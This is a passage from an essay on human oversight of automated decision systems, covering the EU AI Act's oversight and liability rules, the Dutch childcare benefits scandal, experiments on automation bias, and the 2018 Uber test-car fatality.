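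Enforcement will be harder. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the law requires people to be able to oversee the system, while a regulator mostly sees evidence of procedure, such as a training certificate or a name on a rota. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the observation is sound. If an overseer approves every output, the approvals alone don't show a regulator whether the system is excellent or the overseer has stopped reading.

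Article 26 also does not require the deployer to publish the overseer's name or job title. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that "Nobody says who exactly the person is". McClune adds that companies often give the job to whoever is already there, including former senior staff who have returned as contractors. These contractors may be more competent than anyone else at the company but have less authority.

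### "Contrôle humain" and other translations

In the French version of the EU AI Act, *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2024), the heading of Article 14 is "Contrôle humain". This literally translates as "human control", so an English speaker might conclude that the French version gives overseers more power than the English version does.

The rest of the French text shows why that would be a mistake. Translators used *contrôle* for several English terms:

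| French wording | Where it occurs | Meaning in English |
|---|---|---|
| "contrôle humain" | Article 14 | human oversight |
| "sous leur contrôle" | Article 19, on the provider's logs | under their control |
| "contrôle [...] de leur qualité" | Article 17, on quality management | quality control |
| "autorités de contrôle" | Recital 10, on data protection | supervisory authorities |

The French word *contrôle* is narrower than the English "control", as Bovens noted. A ticket inspection on a train is a *contrôle*, even though the inspector does not operate the train. "Contrôle humain" is therefore a reasonable translation of "human oversight", but it may suggest only checking after the event, and Article 14 requires more than that.

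Other language versions use terms closer in meaning to "watching". The German heading is "Menschliche Aufsicht" and the Spanish one is "Supervisión humana". The Italian term is "sorveglianza umana", whose first word is related to the English "surveillance". Manis (2026) uses the Italian term throughout *La sorveglianza umana come presidio nell'AI Act*.

EU law exists in 24 official languages, all equally authentic. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that interpreting an EU rule involves comparing the language versions. Where they diverge, the court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the law. A French employee therefore could not claim extra powers from the word *contrôle*, nor could an Italian company use the word *sorveglianza* to justify only watching.

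The French version of Article 14(4) differs little from the English. It also lists disregarding and reversing an output, and it uses "bouton d'arrêt" for the stop button. It translates "override" as "remplacer" (replace), which is slightly narrower, but an overseer who wanted to block an output without replacing it could rely on the power to disregard it.

The headings are more dangerous outside the courts. If a French subsidiary promises "contrôle humain" in its AI policy and head office translates this as "human control", the company is promising in English a power that perhaps nobody at the subsidiary has. A company can avoid this by copying the list of abilities, instead of the heading, into its policy.

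### Gates and switches

Overriding an output can mean withholding an approval or intervening in a process that would otherwise continue. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" blur this difference, and defines both by cause and effect. It calls a human in the loop a gate, because every decision must go through that person, and a human on the loop a switch.

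To tell a gate from a switch, one can ask what happens if the person does nothing. If a loan application waits in a queue until an officer approves it, the officer is a gate. If the system refuses the application at midnight unless the officer objects, the officer is a switch. An officer who must sign is still a gate, even when they sign without reading. An older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, put approval and a limited time to veto on neighbouring levels, as though the second gave the machine only slightly more authority. Baum and Laux see a change in kind, because the process stops if the officer doesn't approve but continues if the officer doesn't veto.

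Baum and Laux apply the distinction to two EU laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". As worded, this requires a gate, since a person must take part in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which Baum and Laux understand as a working switch and someone prepared to use it. A gate can be perfunctory, as when an employee clicks "approve" three hundred times a day without overseeing the decisions. They conclude that a good switch may protect people better than a gate of this kind.

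The contrast is less sharp in practice. EU data protection authorities have long advised that token human involvement does not satisfy Article 22, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux mention, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a later review by a lender's employee may come too late to prevent Article 22 from applying. Unlike Article 14, Article 22 also lets the person affected demand human intervention and contest the result where an exception allows a fully automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent.

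Article 14 covers gates as well as switches. The rule on biometric matches is a gate, because the deployer may not act until two people have confirmed the match. The clause on automation bias singles out systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers, who are often gates too. Baum and Laux define human oversight as a kind of switch, but say they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms. Their distinction is most useful for working out what a particular overseer can do, and less reliable as a summary of the law.

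The timing of a switch matters as well. Someone who watches a live dashboard can stop a decision before it takes effect, but someone who audits the logs every Friday can usually correct only the system's future behaviour. An employer would struggle to show that a Friday auditor can "reverse" a rejection if the job has already gone to someone else. Baum and Laux also count people who set limits before a system runs as overseers, which matters more for AI agents.

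#### One person in both roles

The same employee may be responsible both for approving an AI system's individual decisions and for stopping the system if necessary. Baum and Laux warn against treating this as harmless. A person whose approval keeps the process moving becomes part of it and may lose the critical distance that an overseer needs. For example, a claims handler who must approve 80 payments a day is poorly placed to report that the system behind those payments is unreliable, because stopping it would also stop the handler's own work.

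The person's judgement can also come to depend on the system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has used alert software for so long that it has shaped their idea of when a patient is in danger. The clinician can still override an alert, but no longer assesses it fully independently.

When nobody else can do the job, Baum and Laux suggest spreading oversight across several levels, so that the front-line employee checks individual decisions while someone independent reviews the overall pattern and compliance with the rules. The designers can also make the system show where the employee's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Baum and Laux acknowledge that neither measure removes the conflict. A second reviewer is probably more dependable than a benchmark, since the reviewer has no daily target to meet, but that person needs authority to stop the system as well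 as to write a report.

### Who answers if the overseer fails

Suppose a competent overseer has the necessary training, time and authority, and still misses an obvious error. The provider has built a system that people can oversee, and the deployer has assigned a suitable person to oversee it. Oversight has failed, but it is hard to find a breach of duty by either of them, because the Act requires them to make oversight possible and does not guarantee that it will work.

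The Act does not define accountability. Constantino infers a definition from its recitals, which refer to the guidelines of the Commission's expert group, and concludes that the Act treats accountability mainly as the responsibility of developers and deployers for lawful AI. Among the operative articles, Article 17 uses the idea most clearly. It requires a provider to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This framework divides responsibilities within the provider but does not create a forum that could question anyone. Article 26 has no equivalent requirement for deployers.

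Public authorities do provide a forum, but for organisations. Providers must supply documents that show compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with any action the authority takes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, gives the Commission's AI Office similar powers over some systems, including certain systems that run on a company's own general-purpose model. The Office can order a company to explain its system, must present preliminary findings before it decides, and can impose fines. The company is therefore accountable in Bovens's narrow sense.

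The Act's penalties apply to "operators", a term that includes deployers, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its guide to deployers' obligations. An individual overseer who uses the system on a company's behalf as an employee is not normally a deployer, so an authority would fine the company rather than the overseer.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink argues that the overseer may still become a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. The rule on fines only partly addresses this concern, because it does not prevent an employer from dismissing the overseer or from telling an authority that it had assigned a trained person with full authority who failed to act. Training records and a written grant of authority help the employer show that it complied with Article 26, but they also make it easier to blame the overseer.

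The requirement to support overseers is their best protection, since an employer who assigned 300 cases an hour would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support. A separate rule on training, Article 4, was weakened in 2026. It had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be trained.

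### Compensation and the manufacturer's control

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate people who are harmed, and the Act leaves claims for damages to other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced the withdrawal of the proposal on 11 February 2025, and Bauer reports that nothing has replaced it.

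The withdrawal left claims based on fault to the law of each member state. Someone harmed by a deployer's careless overseer must generally prove the fault and that it caused the damage, unless national law or a special rule eases the burden. That may require logs and internal instructions that the deployer holds. The outcome of a claim could differ between two countries even if companies in both use the same system and are subject to Article 14.

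A new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Courts can order disclosure of evidence and may presume a defect or a causal link, for example when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

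The Directive gives "control" another meaning. A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies or modifies its components, including software, or authorises someone else to do so. It is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply software updates, either itself or through another company.

This definition affects how long the manufacturer remains liable. Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can repair a dangerous fault remotely therefore cannot rely on the fact that the product was safe when sold.

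This ties accountability to control more closely than the AI Act does, because whoever can change the product must answer for leaving it dangerous. But that control is quite different from an overseer's. A manufacturer may be able to update a system in a thousand hospitals without seeing any of its outputs, while the doctor who watches it in one hospital can override a result but cannot repair the software.

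The Directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough for a claim. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system may be compensated, but a job applicant rejected by a defective ranking system generally will not be. Liability falls on manufacturers and others in the supply chain, and usually not on an employer who only uses the system.

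### Dates, standards and guidance

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties. For the purposes in Annex III, which include recruitment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For products under Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU gave the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as reasons for the delay.

If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has gone on sale, so a supplier could launch a hiring system in November 2027 and sell identical copies for years afterwards without meeting Article 14. Its customers would not have to meet Article 26 either. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has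 not changed.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. In April 2026, Nannini, Smith and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the working draft was still confidential and had not reached public consultation. The bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The standard could settle practical matters that Article 14 leaves open, such as how a provider should show that people can oversee a system effectively.

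Official guidance is also late. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk. Separate guidelines will cover the requirements. The amended Act calls for guidance on Articles 14 and 26 but sets no date for it.

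Under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's high-risk status, because it does not change what the system is for, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its summary. The "principal basis" test in the US memorandum leaves agencies more room to argue that human involvement does change a system's status. The EU has a narrower exception for systems that do not significantly influence decisions, such as those that perform a preparatory task, but the exception never covers an Annex III system that profiles people.

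### The three questions for a hiring system

Recruitment software that screens and ranks applicants is high-risk under Annex III, as Nannini and colleagues note. Take an invented retailer that buys such a system from a supplier and assigns a recruiter to oversee it. Once the duties apply, EU law gives these answers:

| | Who can see? | Who can change or stop it? | Who must answer, and to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
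| Recruiter | Must be able to monitor the system and interpret its rankings | Must be able to override a ranking and interrupt the system | Answers to the retailer as an employee |
| Retailer (deployer) | Must monitor the system and keep the logs it holds for at least six months | Must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Answers to the market surveillance authority, which can fine it, and to applicants under other rules |
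| Supplier (provider) | Must follow the system's performance after sale | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | Answers to the market surveillance authority, which can fine it |

The retailer must also tell applicants that it uses the system. Under Article 86 of the Act, an applicant significantly affected by the decision can ask the retailer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority, and may have a claim under the GDPR or equality law. These routes make the retailer answerable, but none entitles the applicant to question the recruiter.

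Each question therefore has an answer on paper. But suppose the system ranks 2,000 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20. The system marks down people with career gaps, and so rejects many women who took time off to raise children. The recruiter is a gate for the top 20, because none of them gets an interview unless the recruiter invites them. For the other 1,980, the recruiter is at most a switch, because the system rejects them by default. The unlawful decisions are among these 1,980 applications, which the recruiter doesn't read.

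Who has broken the AI Act depends on why the recruiter missed the rejected applications. If the software hid them, the supplier probably failed to make effective oversight possible. If the recruiter could open them but had no time, the retailer probably failed to provide the necessary support. If the recruiter had time but trusted the ranking, there may be no breach of Article 14 or of the duty to assign a suitable person. The retailer could still be liable for discrimination, because equality law applies to how it selected its staff, regardless of how well anyone oversaw the software.

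The retailer could reduce the risk by instructing a named recruiter to read a random sample of rejected applications every week, before the rejections go out, and allowing the recruiter to suspend the system without asking a manager. The head of personnel would answer to the board for the sample size and for any week in which nobody read the sample.

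## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Years before EU legislators wrote Article 14 of the AI Act, officials at the Dutch tax authority reviewed the output of an algorithm that screened childcare benefit claims. Each reviewer could approve a claim, yet the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Managers, ministers, judges, a regulator and members of parliament each saw part of what was happening, but for years none of them had to answer for it.

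About 583,000 Dutch households received the benefit in 2020. It covered up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for the poorest families and a third for the richest. The authority paid in advance and checked entitlement later, so parents sometimes had to return money. From 2011 politicians pressed for tougher action against fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the authority introduced a "risk classification model" to decide which claims its staff should examine.

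### How the model selected claims

The Dutch data protection regulator reconstructed the process in July 2020, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*:

1. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery.
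3. Each month the model gave every new or amended claim a score between 0 and 1. The more a claim resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher its score.
4. The system approved low-scoring claims automatically.
5. It sent the riskiest claims to officials. An employee described a monthly list of the 100 highest scores. The authority also said that staff checked, in principle, every claim above 0.8 and then the next highest.
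6. During the review the authority could hold back payment and ask the parent for evidence. If the official approved the claim, the parent received the arrears.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the regulator could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The director of the benefits division said that being non-Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score without other indicators. The authority dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator found only later that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory.

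Reviewers saw the claim but not the indicators behind its score. The tax authority told the regulator that the official "does not know why the system selects a case". Reviewers therefore could not see when nationality had raised a family's score, or distinguish useful warnings from spurious ones. They did know that the system had ranked each family they reviewed among the month's riskiest, so they did not start from a neutral position.

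These officials were gates in Baum and Laux's sense, with control over individual claims and none over the model.

### What happened to the families

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses documents from the regulator and parliament to trace what followed. A family selected by the model had its payments suspended immediately. Officials asked for more proof, and often refused to explain what was missing or which information they thought was false. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop future benefits over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. The debts easily reached tens of thousands of euros. Poorer families had received larger benefits, so they often owed the most.

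Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a small error. If that parent had also received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the authority added a finding of "intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. Parents with this finding could not repay in instalments. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and marriages broke up under the strain.

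The model caused only part of this. A separate team investigated organised fraud and often treated whole groups as suspects. For example, after an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, the authority investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The repayment practice was another cause, and it applied however a family had come under suspicion. The authority reclaimed a year's benefit over a signature, and it would still have done so if a reviewer had understood every score.

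### Who could have stopped it

In July 2020 the lower house of parliament set up a committee, which questioned ministers and senior officials under oath to establish what they had known. The committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in 2020. The report and the regulator's findings make it possible to compare what each body could see with what it could do.

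| Body | What it could see | Could it stop the practice? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The claim, without the reasons for its score | Only for one claim at a time | None from the inquiry, whose remit excluded junior officials |
| Senior managers | The scorecards, complaints and internal legal advice | Yes, by changing the model and the repayment practice | Questioning under oath in 2020; prosecutors opened no criminal investigation |
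| Ministers | Warnings from 2013, often incomplete | Yes | One resigned in 2019 and the whole cabinet in 2021 |
| Administrative courts | Appeals by individual parents | Yes, by annulling decisions | Criticism by the inquiry |
| Data protection regulator | Tip-offs from April 2017 | Yes, by ordering an end to unlawful processing | None |
| National Ombudsman | Complaints about the treatment of 232 families | No, it could only recommend | None |
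| Parliament | Complaints, the Ombudsman's report and ministers' answers | Yes, by changing the law or dismissing ministers | None beyond ordinary elections |

Most of these bodies had enough formal power, so a lack of control poorly explains why the scandal lasted so long. The regulator's investigation shows how oversight can fail even when the overseer has formal power. In July 2017, after the first tip-off, the tax authority told the regulator in writing that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. The director of benefits did not admit until April 2019, six months after the nationality indicator had been removed, that the authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

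Judges could have annulled the decisions that parents challenged, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted that a family could lose its whole entitlement over any defect. The Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag concluded that the law had never compelled this reading. Because judges are independent, ministers could hardly have punished them for it, and rightly so, but this also meant that nobody could demand an explanation while the rulings still mattered.

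Parliament, to which ministers were accountable, had itself passed a law without a hardship clause. The committee found that ministers had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete and incorrect information. The house had left its own role out of the committee's remit, but the committee blamed the legislature anyway.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Managers set the advice aside, and Palmen had no power to make them follow it. According to the committee, several ministries shared the work, and for too long nobody at the top took responsibility for the whole. This explanation resembles Thompson's problem of many hands.

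### Resignation, fines and compensation

The Dutch state can reasonably claim that it was eventually held to account. The committee's hearings met nearly all of Bovens's requirements for accountability, since ministers and senior officials had to appear before a forum that questioned them and passed judgement. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the committee's report.

The cabinet's resignation was a weak consequence, since an election was due two months later. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, had led every government since 2010, including the one that tightened the fraud policy. His party won the election, and he was leading a new cabinet within a year. The resignation also applied equally to ministers who had received warnings and those who had never dealt with benefits. Some politicians had already stepped down individually. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible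 for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019, and the former social affairs minister Lodewijk Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party the day before the cabinet fell.

In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister then in charge, recalled accepting the regulator's conclusions and leaving the consequences to the regulator. In December 2021, more than four and a half years after the first tip-off, the regulator imposed a fine of €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality. A fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fell on the finance minister as the body legally in charge of the data, so the state was in effect paying itself, and no official lost any money. English data protection law calls the body in that position the "controller", while the Dutch term for the same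 role, *verwerkingsverantwoordelijke*, means roughly "the one responsible for the processing".

The regulator saw little deterrent effect. It reported that public bodies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms and that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

#### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused. Six years later, officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, according to the state secretary's half-yearly letter to parliament, in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The remaining task is to compensate parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment.

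Parents can claim these extra damages through a government website or through SGH, a foundation that bases the amount on the parent's own account of what happened. Four in five choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). SGH settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary who has to close that gap.

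Three other matters remain open:

- **Children taken into care.** The government had promised to review the file of every affected child whom the authorities had removed from home. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now.
- **Procedure.** A bill that reached parliament in October would set clearer steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities, as Enneking (2026), in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, describes.
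- **Children's own claims.** On 25 November a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards one affected mother's children. It could have foreseen that years of reclaiming money would harm them, Van Arendonk (2026), in *Rechter oordeelt*, reports. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of parliament, put questions to the state secretary about the ruling on 3 December.

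The recovery operation has also had an oversight failure. The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them at least €30,000, a total of at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored several internal warnings and that the error delayed help for the real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back, which is understandable given how the scandal began.

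Compensation matters greatly to the families, but it is redress and does not oblige anyone to explain a decision. A standard payment is quick because nobody has to establish who did what to whom. Amnesty International also objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination. Ministers did answer to parliament, though late and collectively. There is much less evidence that senior officials or judges ever had to answer in a way that could have had consequences for them.

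### What reviewers achieve in experiments

The Dutch reviewers worked under poor conditions, so their failure does not prove that human review is useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a US researcher on government algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green objects that all three approaches assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which they mostly cannot. The policies may do harm by making a faulty system look safe. They can also shift blame from the agency's leaders to the front-line employee, who becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

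Green had tested that ability with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 online workers each read descriptions of 25 criminal defendants and estimated the risk of releasing them before trial. Some also saw an algorithm's prediction. These participants predicted better than the others but worse than the algorithm alone, so their corrections added errors on balance. They could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. Seeing its predictions also raised their estimates more for black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

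In a larger experiment by the same pair, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), 2,140 participants decided whether to release defendants or grant government loans. Seeing risk scores changed how much weight they gave to risk compared with other aims. In the loans task they became more cautious and gave out 8.3 per cent less aid. In the pretrial task the shift widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. This loss of control is subtler than following a wrong prediction, because a person can overrule any individual score and still adopt the algorithm's emphasis on risk.

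All these participants were laypeople with little at stake. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The professionals made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated by gender or one designed to be fair. They followed both systems' recommendations equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased with the fair system, but their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

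These findings give reason to doubt that the recruiter in the hiring example would notice unfair rankings. Better training alone might not help, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions and a reviewer sees one case at a time.

The design of the task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. An agency that makes officials justify each override, but not each approval, may therefore discourage the interventions it wants. The study also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

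Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not, perhaps because the benefits scandal had just been in the news. Because the experiments compared algorithms with human experts, they do not rule out that participants trusted both too much.

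The better evidence for human review comes from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused a system to show staff some wrong risk scores for reports of child abuse. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff could compare the score with their own information about each family. The Dutch reviewers had the file but not the reasons for the score, so they could not test it.

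### Whether answerability makes reviewers more careful

Reviewers who rely too much on a machine might do so less if they had to answer for their decisions. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in which students had to monitor gauges and respond to problems.

Their earlier experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), measured the bias itself. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events, while students whose aid failed to flag those events responded to only 59 per cent. Many also followed the aid when it was wrong, although reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

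*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) describes an experiment in which some students learned that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. This accountability therefore improved their oversight, but accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit.

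Other work gives this result mixed support:

- **Professional pilots.** Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already tried a similar manipulation on airline pilots in a simulator, in *Automation Bias* (1998), and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. That is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable.
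- **Personnel selection.** Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, in *Check the Box!* (2023), reminded some participants that they were responsible for choosing between job applicants with the help of an AI system. The reminder did not make them check more. Telling participants that the system could make mistakes did.
- **Shared work.** In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people inspect circuit boards, half of them after a robot had already checked the boards. Those who followed the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed. This supports the idea indirectly, since people who share responsibility may feel less answerable, but they may also just have trusted the robot.

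Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in another experiment from 2000 that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. This casts some doubt on the EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, although the rule requires them to do so separately.

Wider research on accountability offers a plausible explanation for the conflict between the student and pilot results. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of that research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an informed audience whose views they do not know. The audience must also care about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. Pilots already work under similar conditions, so an experimenter can add little. Telling someone that they are "responsible",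 as in the hiring study, creates no audience, and many AI policies do something similar.

The Dutch tax authority held its staff accountable for recovering money. It had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough from parents to cover its own costs, which gave officials a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not an accusation was correct. Clearing an innocent family counted against that target. To get the benefit that Skitka and colleagues measured, the authority would have had to ask its reviewers and their managers to explain why they had wrongly accused families.

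## The fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first death in a crash involving an autonomous test vehicle. Prosecutors charged only the person sitting in the car, whereas in the Dutch benefits scandal, few of the many people who had the power to intervene had to answer for failing to use it.

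The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added software that steered, accelerated and braked along a mapped route. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which made her a human on the loop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The title of its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the car as controlled by the software, but the report gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

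### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that the object would stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
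| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classified her as a bicycle, first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
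| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it changed the type, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. It then predicted her path from the type alone, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

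Uber had also restricted emergency braking. The software could brake at up to 0.71 g, although the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the software allowed, it waited one second without alerting the operator, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. If braking within the limit still could not prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

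The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the two companies, the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in tests at a British centre, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system on, so the problem could have been solved.

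### What the operator could have done

Vasquez's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she looked down 34 per cent of the time and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road earlier that evening.

She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested these accounts.

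The case for holding Vasquez responsible is strong. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was 243 feet away and entering the next lane. Street lights lit her path, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber prohibited operators from using phones, and the tablet showed nothing that required her attention.

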